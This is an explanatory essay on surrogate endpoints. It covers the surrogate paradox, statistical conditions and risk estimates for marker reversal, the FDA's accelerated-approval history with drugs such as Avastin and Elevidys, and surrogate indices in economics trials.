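Nobody can see which row a patient belongs in, because a trial records a patient's reading with the drug or without it, never both. An untreated patient with a high reading could come from the first row, where 11% die, or the second, where 3% do, and researchers need further assumptions to tell which. Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, questioned how much the method helps researchers estimate the effects they care about. In the second row, drug B reduces deaths from 3% to 2%, but comparing patients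 within the row can't show whether the lower reading or an off-pathway effect prevented those deaths.

### The surrogate paradox and its three routes

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, showed that a marker can meet even Frangakis and Rubin's definition and still point the wrong way. A treatment can improve the marker, and improving the marker can improve the outcome, yet the treatment can make the outcome worse. They named this the surrogate paradox. Later writers usually apply the name more broadly, requiring only that a better marker be associated with a better outcome, not that it cause one.

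*Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) examines three ways the paradox can arise. The most familiar is that the treatment affects the outcome through a pathway that bypasses the marker, which is the usual explanation for CAST.

A hidden common cause of the marker and the outcome can also produce the paradox. Suppose that half of all patients are robust and half are frail, and that 80% of the robust patients but only 20% of the frail ones have high levels of a certain protein in their blood. The protein raises a robust patient's risk of death from 2% to 3% and a frail patient's from 10% to 11%. But only 4.6% of patients with high levels die, compared with 8.4% of the others, because most patients with high levels are robust. A drug that gives everyone high levels of the protein, and does nothing else, raises the overall death rate from 6.5% to 7%. Ju and Geng (2010),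 in *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions*, showed that unobserved common causes can produce the paradox even when raising the marker would improve the outcome on average.

In the third route, a treatment may improve the marker in some people, while the marker matters only in others. This can happen without a side effect or a hidden common cause. Suppose a treatment raises a marker by 10 points in 80 people and lowers it by 10 points in another 20. The marker affects the risk of death only in those 20, for whom each additional point lowers the risk by one percentage point.

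The average marker value improves by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. The 80 people gain nothing from their higher values. For each of the other 20, the risk of death rises by 10 percentage points, so two more of the 100 people die.

Someone who knew only the averages would have predicted a benefit. A one-point rise in everybody's marker would reduce the overall death rate by 0.2 percentage points, so a six-point rise should reduce it by 1.2. The mistake is to average first and multiply afterwards. Multiplying each person's change in the marker by what a point is worth to that person, and then averaging, gives

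average benefit = average change × average value of a point + covariance

−2 = 6 × 0.2 − 3.2

The covariance is positive if the marker rises most in the people who gain most from a rise. Here it is negative, and large enough to reverse the sign of the overall effect. A law on AI testing could fail in the same way if it led nine labs with harmless models to run more evaluations and the one lab with a dangerous model to run fewer. The risk would then increase even though the average number of evaluations went up.

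### Conditions that preserve the sign

According to *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, VanderWeele suggested asking three questions before relying on a marker. Might the treatment do harm without going through the marker? Might the marker and the outcome be related only because something else affects both? Might the treatment change the marker in different people from those whose outcome depends on it? If the answer to all three is "probably not", the marker is more trustworthy, but this is a matter of judgement.

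Statisticians have also worked out formal conditions that rule the paradox out. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives a version that Parast and colleagues proved in 2024. Let S be the marker and Y the outcome, with higher values better for both, and let the superscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without treatment. There are three conditions:

1. P(Yᵃ > y | Sᵃ = s) increases with s, so patients with higher marker values do better.
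2. P(S¹ > s) ≥ P(S⁰ > s) for every s, so whatever level one picks, at least as many treated as untreated patients are above it.
3. P(Y¹ > y | S¹ = s) ≥ P(Y⁰ > y | S⁰ = s) for every s, so treated patients do at least as well as untreated patients with the same marker value.

The proof has two steps. If the untreated patients had the treated group's marker values but kept their own relationship between marker and outcome, then by the first two conditions their outcomes would improve or stay the same. If they then also had the treated group's relationship, by the third condition their outcomes again wouldn't get worse. They would now match the treated group, so the treated group must do at least as well as the untreated one.

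Researchers can check all three conditions in a trial that measures both the marker and the outcome. A company that has only marker data on its new drug can check the second. Older records of untreated patients may support the first, which the proof requires only for the untreated group. Nobody can check the third, which excludes harmful side effects, until treated patients have died or survived.

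The second condition is stricter than an improvement in the average, and it can give a useful early warning. If all 100 people in the example start with a marker value of 50, the treatment leaves 20 of them at 40, lower than anyone without it. Researchers would notice this before anybody died. But suppose that the 20 start at 60:

| | Share of people | Marker without treatment | Marker with treatment | Deaths without treatment | Deaths with treatment |
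|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk doesn't depend on the marker | 80% | 50 | 60 | 10% | 10% |
| Risk depends on the marker | 20% | 60 | 50 | 5% | 15% |
| Everyone | 100% | 52 | 58 | 9% | 11% |

The treatment now appears simply to raise the marker, with 80% of treated people at 60 compared with 20% of untreated people. The first condition holds too, because in both groups people at 60 die less often than people at 50. Only the third fails. At either marker value, treated people die five percentage points more often than untreated ones. An off-pathway effect would leave exactly the same pattern, although this treatment has none. Researchers who rejected the marker would be right, but they would probably go looking for a side effect that doesn't exist. (The kind of person is also a hidden common cause here, since it affects both the marker and the risk, so this version combines two of the routes.)

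*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) presents criteria that involve only observed data, so researchers can test them. This is an improvement on conditions about what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment, but researchers still need to observe outcomes.

### Harm that a good average can hide

A treatment that helps on average may harm some patients. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) gives the example of a treatment that prevents strokes in everyone. Avoiding strokes lengthens everyone's life, but the treatment still kills some people who take it.

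We can learn very little from a trial alone about how many patients a treatment helps and how many it harms. Suppose that 10% of untreated patients and 8% of treated patients die. The treatment may have saved 2% of patients and harmed nobody. It may also have saved all 10% who would otherwise have died and killed a different 8%. The trial result is consistent with both possibilities and anything in between.

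Assumptions about the marker can narrow this range. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* derives limits on the share of people harmed when the marker and the outcome are both yes-or-no measurements. The analyst has to supply the largest share of people whose marker the treatment could worsen and the largest share for whom a better marker could worsen the outcome. If both are zero, the paper shows that the treatment can harm someone only through an off-pathway effect.

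### Estimating the chance of a reversal

According to Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, VanderWeele considered comparison across many trials the most effective way to assess the risk of a marker pointing the wrong way. Their paper extends a method by Elliott and colleagues, who use the same data as the trial-level R-squared to estimate how often a treatment's effects on the marker and the outcome will have opposite signs. Elliott and colleagues fit a bell-shaped distribution to the pairs of effects and calculate how much of it lies where the marker improves and the outcome gets worse.

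A treatment can improve the marker and worsen the outcome even when the R-squared between the two effects is high. If both effects average zero across trials and the R-squared is 0.75, one in six trials with a better marker will have a worse outcome. With an R-squared of 0.25, one in three will. If instead the treatments usually work, so that both effects average two standard deviations above zero, the chance that the next trial combines a better marker with a worse outcome is only about 2%, even with an R-squared of zero. Markers are therefore most dangerous in fields where the typical intervention does little.

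Elliott and colleagues also calculate the chance of harm once researchers know a new treatment's effect on the marker. In the invented cancer example from the previous section, the formula is

chance that the drug raises deaths = Φ[(0.02 + 0.6x) ÷ 0.1]

where x is the logarithm of the marker's hazard ratio, 0.1 is the standard deviation of the prediction error, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

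| Hazard ratio for the marker | Chance that the drug raises deaths |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 33% |
| 0.80 | 13% |
| 0.70 | 2.6% |
| 0.60 | 0.2% |

This is more informative than the surrogate threshold effect alone. A drug with a hazard ratio of 0.80 misses the threshold of 0.69 but is much more likely to reduce deaths than to increase them. For someone willing to accept a 5% chance of harm, a ratio of about 0.73 would be enough. The table assumes the effect on the marker is known exactly, while the full method also allows for measurement error.

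Shafie Khorassani and colleagues calculate the risk of reversal separately for different kinds of patients. A new trial that enrols a different mix of patients may have a greater risk than earlier trials suggested. This approach requires much more data, and they acknowledge that they often can't include many characteristics whose effects vary from trial to trial.

Like the trial-level R-squared, all these probabilities come from earlier treatments, so a calculated risk of 2.6% may mean very little for a drug with a new mechanism.

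### Moving a marker to a new population

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, plan for the worst case instead of estimating a probability. Many earlier methods rely on a convenient assumption about how the same person would have fared with and without treatment. Liu and colleagues consider a range of ways the treated and untreated groups' results could be related, and choose the marker formula that performs best under the least favourable of them.

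The method scores a formula by how much it improves predictions of each person's treatment effect, so ignoring the marker scores zero. With a single marker, the relevant quantity is the treatment's effect on the marker multiplied by its effect on the outcome, averaged over patients. If the data are consistent with both positive and negative values of this average, any use of the marker might score below zero, so the method ignores the marker. This caution may discard useful information when the worst case is not the real one.

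The method requires only facts recorded before treatment, such as age, to apply the marker to a new population. It assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would have the same pattern of markers and outcomes in both populations. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with kidney disease, using the change in the kidneys' filtration rate over 18 months as a marker for the change over two years. This is an easy test, because the marker and the outcome are the same measurement taken six months apart. The original trial must also have recorded outcomes under the treatment being studied, so the method can apply a marker to new patients but not to a new drug.

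*Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners*, also from 2026, looks for the kinds of patients in whom a surrogate is strong enough to use. It tests this on HbA1c as a surrogate for fasting blood glucose. Both are markers, so a successful test would not show in which patients lowering HbA1c prevents deaths.

### AI predictions as surrogates in drug studies

Researchers have begun to use an AI model's prediction of the outcome as the marker. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) use heart failure as an example in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*. Developers train a model on untreated patients to predict heart failure from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Researchers then give the model two ECGs from each treated patient, one from before treatment and one from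 after. If the recordings are two years apart, the model predicts seven years ahead from the first and five years ahead from the second, so both predictions refer to the same date. The estimated treatment effect is the average difference between them.

Dean and colleagues list six assumptions that this requires. Three are testable: ECGs like those of the treated patients must appear in the training data, an older ECG must add no information to a newer one, and the ECG before treatment must be enough to predict what would have happened without treatment. The other three are not testable: the treatment must be well defined, treated patients must resemble the training patients apart from their treatment, and a given ECG must imply the same risk after treatment as in untreated patients.

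The last of these is essentially Prentice's criterion, and a more accurate model doesn't guarantee that it holds. A model might predict heart failure almost perfectly in untreated patients and still miss the harm from a drug that damages the heart in a way that doesn't show on the ECG. It might also miss damage that does show, if no untreated patient ever had that kind of damage. Dean and colleagues are more confident where AI only automates a measurement that doctors already make. The FDA has accepted one such tool, AIM-MASH, for assessing tissue samples in trials for a fatty liver disease. If the older measurement was a poor surrogate, the automated version will be one too.

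When the assumptions are doubtful, Dean and colleagues propose following some patients to the true endpoint and using their results to correct the model's predictions. Suppose the model predicts that 10% of patients would develop heart failure without a drug and 7% with it. Researchers follow 100 treated patients, and 11 develop heart failure. The prediction for treated patients was therefore four percentage points too low. The corrected estimate is that the drug raises the risk by one point instead of lowering it by three.

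But with only 100 patients, the 95% margin of error is about six points either way, so the drug might still be beneficial. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 3,800 patients, unless the model were very good at predicting which individuals fall ill. Even then, the 10% figure for patients without the drug would still be a prediction, because everyone in the study took the drug.

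## Approving drugs on unproven markers, 1992–2026

To validate a marker, researchers need patients who have reached the true endpoint. When the marker is new, or the drug works in a new way, there may be no such patients for years. Meanwhile, regulators must decide whether sick people can have the drug.

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, during the HIV epidemic. AIDS was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year, and patients did not want to wait until enough people had died in trials to show whether a drug worked. The procedure lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug changes a marker that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", in the words of the law that FDA's *Project Confirm* quotes. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit. The FDA approved early HIV drugs based on the CD4 count, which turned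 out to be a poor marker, and later ones based on viral load, which turned out to be a good one.

### Three grades of marker

The FDA sorts markers into three grades by how much evidence supports them. The joint FDA and National Institutes of Health glossary calls the lowest grade "candidate." *Has the FDA lost the plot on surrogate endpoints?* (McIntyre, 2024) quotes the agency's wording for the other two.

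| Grade | Evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Researchers are still evaluating whether it predicts benefit | Further research |
| Reasonably likely | A strong rationale from biology or epidemiology, but too little clinical data to validate it | Accelerated approval |
| Validated | A clear biological rationale, and clinical data showing that an effect on the marker predicts a specific benefit | Traditional approval |

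Under this wording, extra heartbeats would probably have counted as "reasonably likely" in 1986, because the biology was plausible and the epidemiology was strong. Markers in AI strategy, such as the number of evaluations that labs run, belong at best in this middle grade, and no trial can raise them to a higher one.

The law gives no probability for "reasonably likely", so experts can accept a marker on rather little evidence. In 2024 the FDA asked its cancer advisers about minimal residual disease, the few cancer cells that sensitive tests can still find after treatment for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Two research groups had pooled trials, one with 4,907 patients and the other with 12,926. Patients with no detectable cells lived longer. The advisers voted for the marker, although McIntyre reports that neither group nor the FDA's own analysis found a significant trial-level association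 with survival.

### From approval to confirmation or withdrawal

Most accelerated approvals have been for cancer drugs, and the usual marker is the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink or disappear. The company and the FDA agree on dates for finishing the confirmatory trial, and the drug's label warns that continued approval may depend on the result. If the trial verifies a benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a traditional one. If it doesn't, the company can withdraw the drug for that use, or the FDA can force the withdrawal after a public hearing.

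Some drugs stay on sale after a failed trial, under what the FDA calls "dangling" approvals. The agency says it may allow this when patients have few other options, the failure has some explanation and another trial is under way.

Approval also makes the confirmatory trial harder to run. Patients who can get a drug from their doctor are reluctant to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. Companies therefore often test the drug at an earlier stage of the disease. A good result there is useful, but it does not show whether the drug helps the patients for whom the FDA first approved it.

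### Bevacizumab for breast cancer

Bevacizumab, sold as Avastin, blocks the growth of the blood vessels that feed tumours. In a trial of 722 patients with advanced breast cancer, adding it to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel doubled median progression-free survival from 5.9 to 11.8 months. Median overall survival was 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 25.2 months without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The FDA's advisers voted 5 to 4 against approval in December 2007, but the agency granted accelerated approval two months later.

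In two more trials, adding bevacizumab to other chemotherapy drugs delayed progression by only about one to three months and did not lengthen survival. Across all three trials, with 2,447 patients in total, the hazard ratio was 0.64 for progression or death but 0.97 for death alone.

In December 2010, the FDA proposed withdrawing the breast-cancer approval. Genentech, the manufacturer, contested the proposal, arguing that the new trials had not tested the drug with paclitaxel, and offered to run one that did. At a hearing in June 2011, some patients testified that the drug was keeping them alive. The FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, revoked the approval that November. She cited the lack of evidence that the drug helped women live longer or better, and its dangerous side effects, including severe high blood pressure, bleeding and heart failure.

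Bevacizumab remained on sale for other cancers, so doctors could still prescribe it. European regulators reviewed the same trials and kept the paclitaxel combination approved. Genentech's argument about intervention classes was reasonable, but in a later trial, bevacizumab with paclitaxel delayed progression by only about two months, so the impressive first result was probably partly luck.

### How many cancer drugs proved their benefit

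Ian Liu, Edward Cliff and Aaron Kesselheim at Harvard examined 129 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2023, counting each use of a drug separately. According to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), 46 of these had at least five years of follow-up, and 20 of the 46 (43%) had shown a clinical benefit, meaning longer survival or better quality of life. McIntyre's account of the results allows a further breakdown of the 46 (the first row is what remains after subtracting the others).

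| Outcome after at least five years | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Converted, with longer survival and better quality of life | 7 |
| Converted, with longer survival only | 7 |
| Converted, with better quality of life only | 6 |
| Converted, with neither | 9 |
| Withdrawn | 10 |
| Trial still going | 7 |

So 14 of the 46, or 30%, had shown longer survival. The journalist Steve Usdin called the study "intellectual malpractice", arguing that a lack of survival data does not show that a drug fails to prolong life. He is right that 43% is a minimum. Two of the drugs without survival data treat chronic myeloid leukaemia, and McIntyre points out that researchers have validated the markers used for that disease. But his objection is weaker for other drugs. The FDA converted capmatinib, a lung-cancer drug, to regular approval after two years. It relied on the same response-based endpoints from the same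 trial, which had no control group and had grown from 97 patients to 160.

Conversions based on response rates have become more common, rising from none of 28 between 2013 and 2020 to 7 of 19 between 2021 and 2023. A confirmatory trial that measures only a marker can confirm that the drug changes the marker, but not that it helps patients.

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers 166 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 (61%) to full approval, companies or the FDA had withdrawn 30 (18%), and 34 were unresolved. Conversion took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal 3.8 years. These medians exclude the unresolved approvals, so the typical wait is longer. IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026), a consultancy's review of the pathway, reports that only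 34 of the 102 converted approvals had a confirmatory trial showing significantly longer survival.

Withdrawals seem to be getting faster. In the Harvard study, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years for drugs approved in 2013 to 3.6 years for those approved in 2017. Some of the apparent speedup is an illusion, because a drug approved in 2017 could not have been on the market for 9.9 years by 2023.

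Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, counted patients rather than approvals, which gives more weight to widely used drugs. They estimated that about 179,000 people on Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people, took a drug under one of 90 cancer approvals during the period of early access. About 45% received a drug that prolonged survival for their cancer, and 17% received one that the company or the FDA later withdrew.

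Naci and colleagues estimated, using a model, that early access gave these patients about 76,000 additional years of life. That is an average of five months per patient, which is a lot for people with advanced cancer. But three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the gain. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. The cost per year gained was $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer.

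### Markers outside cancer

The FDA publishes a table of more than 200 markers that it has accepted or would accept. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* criticizes the table for not giving the strength of the evidence for any marker, and says that companies designing trials treat a listing as permission anyway.

Joshua Wallach and colleagues looked for that evidence on 37 markers in the table that companies can use for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them (59%), they found no published meta-analysis relating the marker to any clinical outcome, according to Emory University. For the other 15, they found 54 meta-analyses covering 109 marker-outcome pairs. An R-squared was reported for 59 pairs, and the evidence was strong for 10 of those, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

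The FDA may have unpublished analyses, and its officials say they also consider biological and epidemiological evidence. But many of these markers can support traditional approval, where a weak marker is more dangerous than in accelerated approval because no confirmatory trial is required.

### Elevidys and the Duchenne drugs

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease that almost always affects boys. Their muscles waste away because they cannot make the protein dystrophin. Most lose the ability to walk by their early teens and die young. Elevidys, a gene therapy from Sarepta, uses a virus to carry a gene for microdystrophin, a shortened version of the protein, into the muscles.

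The FDA gave the gene therapy Elevidys accelerated approval in June 2023 for children aged 4 and 5. The marker was the level in their muscles of microdystrophin, the shortened protein that the therapy's gene produces. Untreated boys have no microdystrophin, so researchers could not study whether those with more of it did better. A high level shows that the gene reached the muscle and is producing the protein, but not that the protein protects muscle. The agency's reviewers wanted to reject the application, but Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, overruled them.

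The confirmatory trial missed its main endpoint four months later. Over a year, treated boys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement, and boys on placebo improved by 1.9 points. The treated boys did better on some secondary measures, such as the time they took to stand up. In June 2024 the FDA nonetheless granted full approval for patients aged 4 and over who can walk, and accelerated approval for those who can't.

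Two patients then died of liver failure, in March and June 2025. BioSpace's *Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy Staves Off Disease Three Years After Treatment* reports that in November the FDA added its most serious type of warning to the label and restricted Elevidys to patients who can walk. According to IntuitionLabs, the approval for patients who cannot walk formally ended in January 2026, 19 months after it began. The liver damage occurred outside the pathway that the marker tracked, so measuring microdystrophin in muscle could not have revealed it.

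Sarepta announced more encouraging results that same month. Three years after treatment, patients' decline on two timed tests was 70% to 73% slower than in a comparison group from outside the trial. The boys on placebo had switched to Elevidys after the first year, so the trial no longer had a randomised comparison, and the outside group may have differed from the treated boys in ways other than treatment.

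Elevidys remains on sale for patients who can walk. Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) reported $102 million in first-quarter sales and began giving an additional drug, meant to protect the liver, to about 25 patients who can't walk. By July, sales were declining and the company had hired a new chief executive, according to *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026).

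Other companies have used the same marker. Pfizer's gene therapy also made muscles produce a shortened dystrophin, but it did not improve boys' movement in a trial reported in 2024. In the opinion piece *FDA Should Demand Proof, Not Just Protein, for Duchenne*, Lee (2026) argues that the FDA should require evidence that microdystrophin predicts benefit before it approves more of these therapies. McIntyre had foreseen that when one drug failed its confirmatory trial, regulators would be unable to tell whether the drug or the marker was at fault, and every other drug approved on that marker would come into doubt.

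The FDA approved eteplirsen, one of Sarepta's older Duchenne drugs, in 2016 because it slightly increased dystrophin. The agency's advisory committee and its own scientists had advised against approval. Ten years later, nobody has confirmed that the drug helps. Two similar Sarepta drugs failed their confirmatory trial in November 2025. Sarepta has applied for full approval of both, citing data from ordinary medical practice, and the FDA is due to decide by 28 February 2027, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta secures early 2027 FDA decision for Duchenne drugs*.

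### The dispute over early access

Supporters of accelerated approval point first to patients who will die before a longer trial ends. At a meeting of the National Academies, the lawyer William Schultz described their view that some patients "do not have time to wait" and will accept the risk that a drug may not work. Richard Pazdur, then head of the FDA's cancer centre, said in an FDA statement that the pathway had given patients earlier access to treatments that "can be practice changing". USC Schaeffer Center (2025) credits it with transforming cancer care and helping to make HIV a controllable disease. Imatinib, which turned chronic myeloid leukaemia from a fatal disease into a manageable one for most patients, also came to market this way.

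A patient can reasonably take a drug that probably won't work. Suppose a drug that works extends life by six months, and one that doesn't shortens it by a month through side effects. Early access then helps on average if more than one drug in seven works, and the cancer audits suggest that the share is well above that.

Critics reply that the bet also affects later patients. Schultz also gave their argument that if drugs are available too early, people won't join trials and nobody will ever learn whether the drugs work. DeMets and colleagues wrote that speed should not come "at the expense of a misleading risk-benefit profile", and wanted the large final trials to measure how patients feel, function or survive unless researchers have validated the marker. Liu said that since the cancer drugs are on the market and insurers pay for them, "there's no reason" not to test them more often on outcomes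 that matter.

The FDA says the pathway has brought cancer drugs to patients a median of 3.1 years sooner, which is also the median time that successful drugs took to be confirmed. Getting a drug sooner benefits patients only if it works, and those given an ineffective drug take it for nothing during those years. The figure also probably overstates the benefit, because a company that could not sell its drug until the final trial ended would have had a strong reason to finish the trial sooner.

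Critics have the better case on enforcement. IntuitionLabs cites a 2022 government review of 278 accelerated approvals, which found that 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials. Of these, 35 were past their planned completion date, four of them by between five and nearly twelve years. Supporters of early access need not defend these delays, since patients who can't wait for a trial still benefit when it is finished.

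### The 2022 reform and the decisions of 2025–2026

In December 2022 Congress authorized the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, or within a set time afterwards. It also created a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug if the company does not pursue the trial diligently.

Two Alzheimer's drugs, aducanumab and lecanemab, show why it matters to start confirmatory trials early. Both clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The FDA gave aducanumab accelerated approval in 2021 against its advisers' recommendation. Medicare agreed to pay for it only within approved trials, and its maker, Biogen, abandoned both the drug and its confirmatory trial in 2024. Lecanemab's confirmatory trial was almost complete when the drug received accelerated approval in January 2023. The trial showed a benefit, and the FDA converted the drug to traditional approval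 that July.

Under draft FDA guidance from January 2025, a confirmatory trial counts as under way only if the company's progress and plans give "sufficient assurance to expect timely completion" (as quoted by RAPS). BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?* notes that this leaves much room for interpretation. The guidance is not binding, and the law allows but does not oblige the FDA to require an early start.

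The agency has since removed several long-standing approvals. The table gives four cases from IntuitionLabs' list.

| Drug and use | Accelerated approval | Withdrawn | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocaliva, a liver disease | 2016 | November 2025 | No verified benefit after nine years |
| Andexxa, reversing blood thinners | 2018 | December 2025 | Blood clots in 14.6% of patients, against 6.9% with usual care |
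| Elevidys, patients who can't walk | 2024 | January 2026 | Fatal liver failure |
| Tazverik, two cancers | 2020 | June 2026 | More new blood cancers in the confirmatory trial |

Three of the four left the market because of harm. The clearest earlier case is Pepaxto, a myeloma drug that the FDA approved in 2021 because it shrank tumours. In its confirmatory trial, more patients died on Pepaxto than on the comparison drug, but the FDA did not issue its final decision to withdraw its approval until February 2024.

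A drug that merely fails to help can stay on the market much longer. Zepzelca, a drug for a type of lung cancer, has failed to prolong survival in two confirmatory trials, the second in June 2026. It was still on sale for its original use that August.

The FDA's standards have also changed with its leadership. Kemp and Prasad (2017), in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, argued that the use of surrogates in cancer often went beyond what regulators' own guidance allowed. Vinay Prasad later ran the FDA centre that regulates gene therapies, but he and the commissioner, Marty Makary, had left by mid-2026. Gardner (2026), in *Regenxbio to resubmit gene therapy as FDA backtracks on another drug rejection*, describes the agency reversing a series of rejections from Makary's time that seemed to contradict earlier agreements with companies. One of the rejected drugs was Regenxbio's gene therapy for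 Hunter syndrome, a rare inherited disease, which the company then planned to resubmit.

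## Predicting long-run effects in economics and software, 2016–2026

Economists often wait even longer for results than drug regulators do. It can take decades to find out whether a programme for young children raises their lifetime earnings. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) proposed combining several short-run results into one prediction of the long-run result, then estimating the programme's effect on that prediction. Economists have since tried the method on old trials whose long-run results they already knew. Software companies can check much sooner whether their short-run markers predict long-run results.

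### The surrogate index

The method uses two sets of data. One comes from a trial, where researchers know who received the treatment and how everyone was doing a year or two later, but not the final outcome. The other consists of ordinary records that contain the same short-run results and the final outcome, but don't show who was treated. The calculation has three steps:

1. Use the records to find a formula that predicts the final outcome from the short-run results.
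2. Apply the formula to everyone in the trial. A person's predicted outcome is their surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average index of the untreated group from that of the treated group.

For example, suppose that smaller classes raise pupils' maths scores by 4 points and their reading scores by 2. In school records, each extra maths point goes with a 0.5-point higher percentage chance of graduating, and each extra reading point with a 0.3-point higher one. The predicted effect on graduation is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points. (These numbers are invented.)

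Athey and colleagues, in a 2025 version of the paper, set out three assumptions that the method requires:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Among people with the same recorded characteristics, chance alone decides who gets the treatment. A randomised trial guarantees this.
- **Surrogacy.** Treated and untreated people with the same short-run results have the same final outcomes on average. This is Prentice's criterion, applied to all the markers together.
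- **Comparability.** People with the same short-run results have the same final outcomes in the trial as in the records.

Earlier work on surrogates relied on comparability without stating it. A researcher with only the two datasets can't test surrogacy or comparability, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the final outcome.

Using several markers makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of a shop whose adverts describe the product, and whose records show that people who click on the adverts often buy something. If the shop switches to clickbait, many more people will click without wanting to buy, and a prediction of purchases based on clicks alone will be much too high. Adding the time each person spends on the shop's website should reduce the error, since people who were tricked into clicking soon leave.

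### The California job-training test

In the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned welfare recipients in several California counties to a job programme called GAIN or to a control group. In Riverside, where the trial had 5,445 participants, staff urged people to take any job they could find. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2).

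Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's later results and tried to predict them. They used the records of 13,725 people from three other counties, ignoring who had been in the programme there. The table compares their predictions with those of a simpler method, which assumes that the effect so far will last.

| Quarters of data | Average effect so far (points) | Predicted nine-year effect (points) |
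|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the surrogate index came very close to the true effect of 6.4 points, while the simpler method gave almost twice as much because the programme's effect faded. The index also predicted an earnings gain of $239 a quarter, close to the real gain of $249.

The employment test was a little easier than it looks, because the first six quarters, which were used to make the prediction, also make up a sixth of the nine-year average. They contributed about 2 of the 6.4 points. For the remaining seven and a half years, the method implied an average effect of about 5.0 points, which is still very accurate given that the actual effect was about 5.3.

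A researcher in 1990 would not have known that six quarters were enough. After one quarter, the index predicted an effect of 1.1 points with a standard error of only 0.3. This prediction was badly wrong but looked precise, because the standard error accounts for chance but not for a failure of surrogacy.

Athey and colleagues had all the data, so they could test the assumptions. They compared treated and untreated people in Riverside who had the same short-run results. Among people with the same results for one quarter, the treated later did 5.2 points better, so surrogacy clearly failed. The difference was only 0.4 points among people with the same results for six quarters.

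Comparability failed even with six quarters of data. Over the nine years, Riverside residents had an employment rate about 1.1 percentage points lower than people elsewhere with the same short-run results, a difference too large to be explained by chance. This did little harm to the prediction, because an error that is the same for everyone in a county cancels out when researchers subtract the untreated group's average from the treated group's.

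Without the assumptions, the long-run effect is very uncertain. Athey and colleagues calculated that if one drops surrogacy, six quarters of data are consistent with any nine-year effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points. If one keeps surrogacy but drops comparability, the range is −7.6 to +19.4. Both ranges include a reduction in employment, so Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of surrogate indices that researchers have checked against long-run results for particular kinds of programme. The library would serve the same purpose in economics as a well-tested intervention class does in medicine.

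### Nine long-running development trials

In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) tested the surrogate index on nine randomised trials in poorer countries. The treatments included cash grants in Uganda and Sri Lanka, psychotherapy in Pakistan and deworming in Kenya, and the trials followed people for 5 to 20 years. For each long-run outcome, the researchers compared the effect measured in the trial with the effect predicted from earlier surveys.

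The prediction formula came from each trial's own control group instead of from separate records. This made comparability much more likely to hold, so the test was easier than the task a government would face with a new programme.

All ten versions of the method gave predictions that were too low on average. The average shortfall was between 0.05 and 0.07 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures the ordinary spread of the outcome in the control group. The true effects averaged only 0.105 standard deviations, so the predicted effects were between about a third and a half as large as the real ones.

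Bernard and colleagues think the main reason is that the surveys missed some of the ways the treatments worked. If a cash grant raises later income partly through something nobody asked about, the prediction leaves out that part of the effect. Errors in the prediction formula may also have contributed.

Adding more markers reduced the average shortfall only modestly, from 0.059 with the single marker that best predicted the outcome to 0.049 with all of them. The researchers did not find that the error depended on how well the formula predicted individual people's outcomes. Similarly, complete tumour response in breast cancer was a good predictor of individual patients' outcomes but not of a drug's effect on those outcomes.

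Bernard and colleagues suggest treating a surrogate estimate as a reasonable lower bound on the true long-run effect. Relying on that bound is risky for any single programme. In one of their better versions, the errors had a mean of −0.050 and a standard deviation of 0.089. If the errors are normally distributed, about three in ten predictions are too high.

The suggestion also assumes that the programme is beneficial. When the researchers plotted predicted effects against measured ones, the average slope was only 0.3, so a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations would produce a prediction of about 0.09. If predictions shrink towards zero like this, the harm from a bad programme will look smaller than it is.

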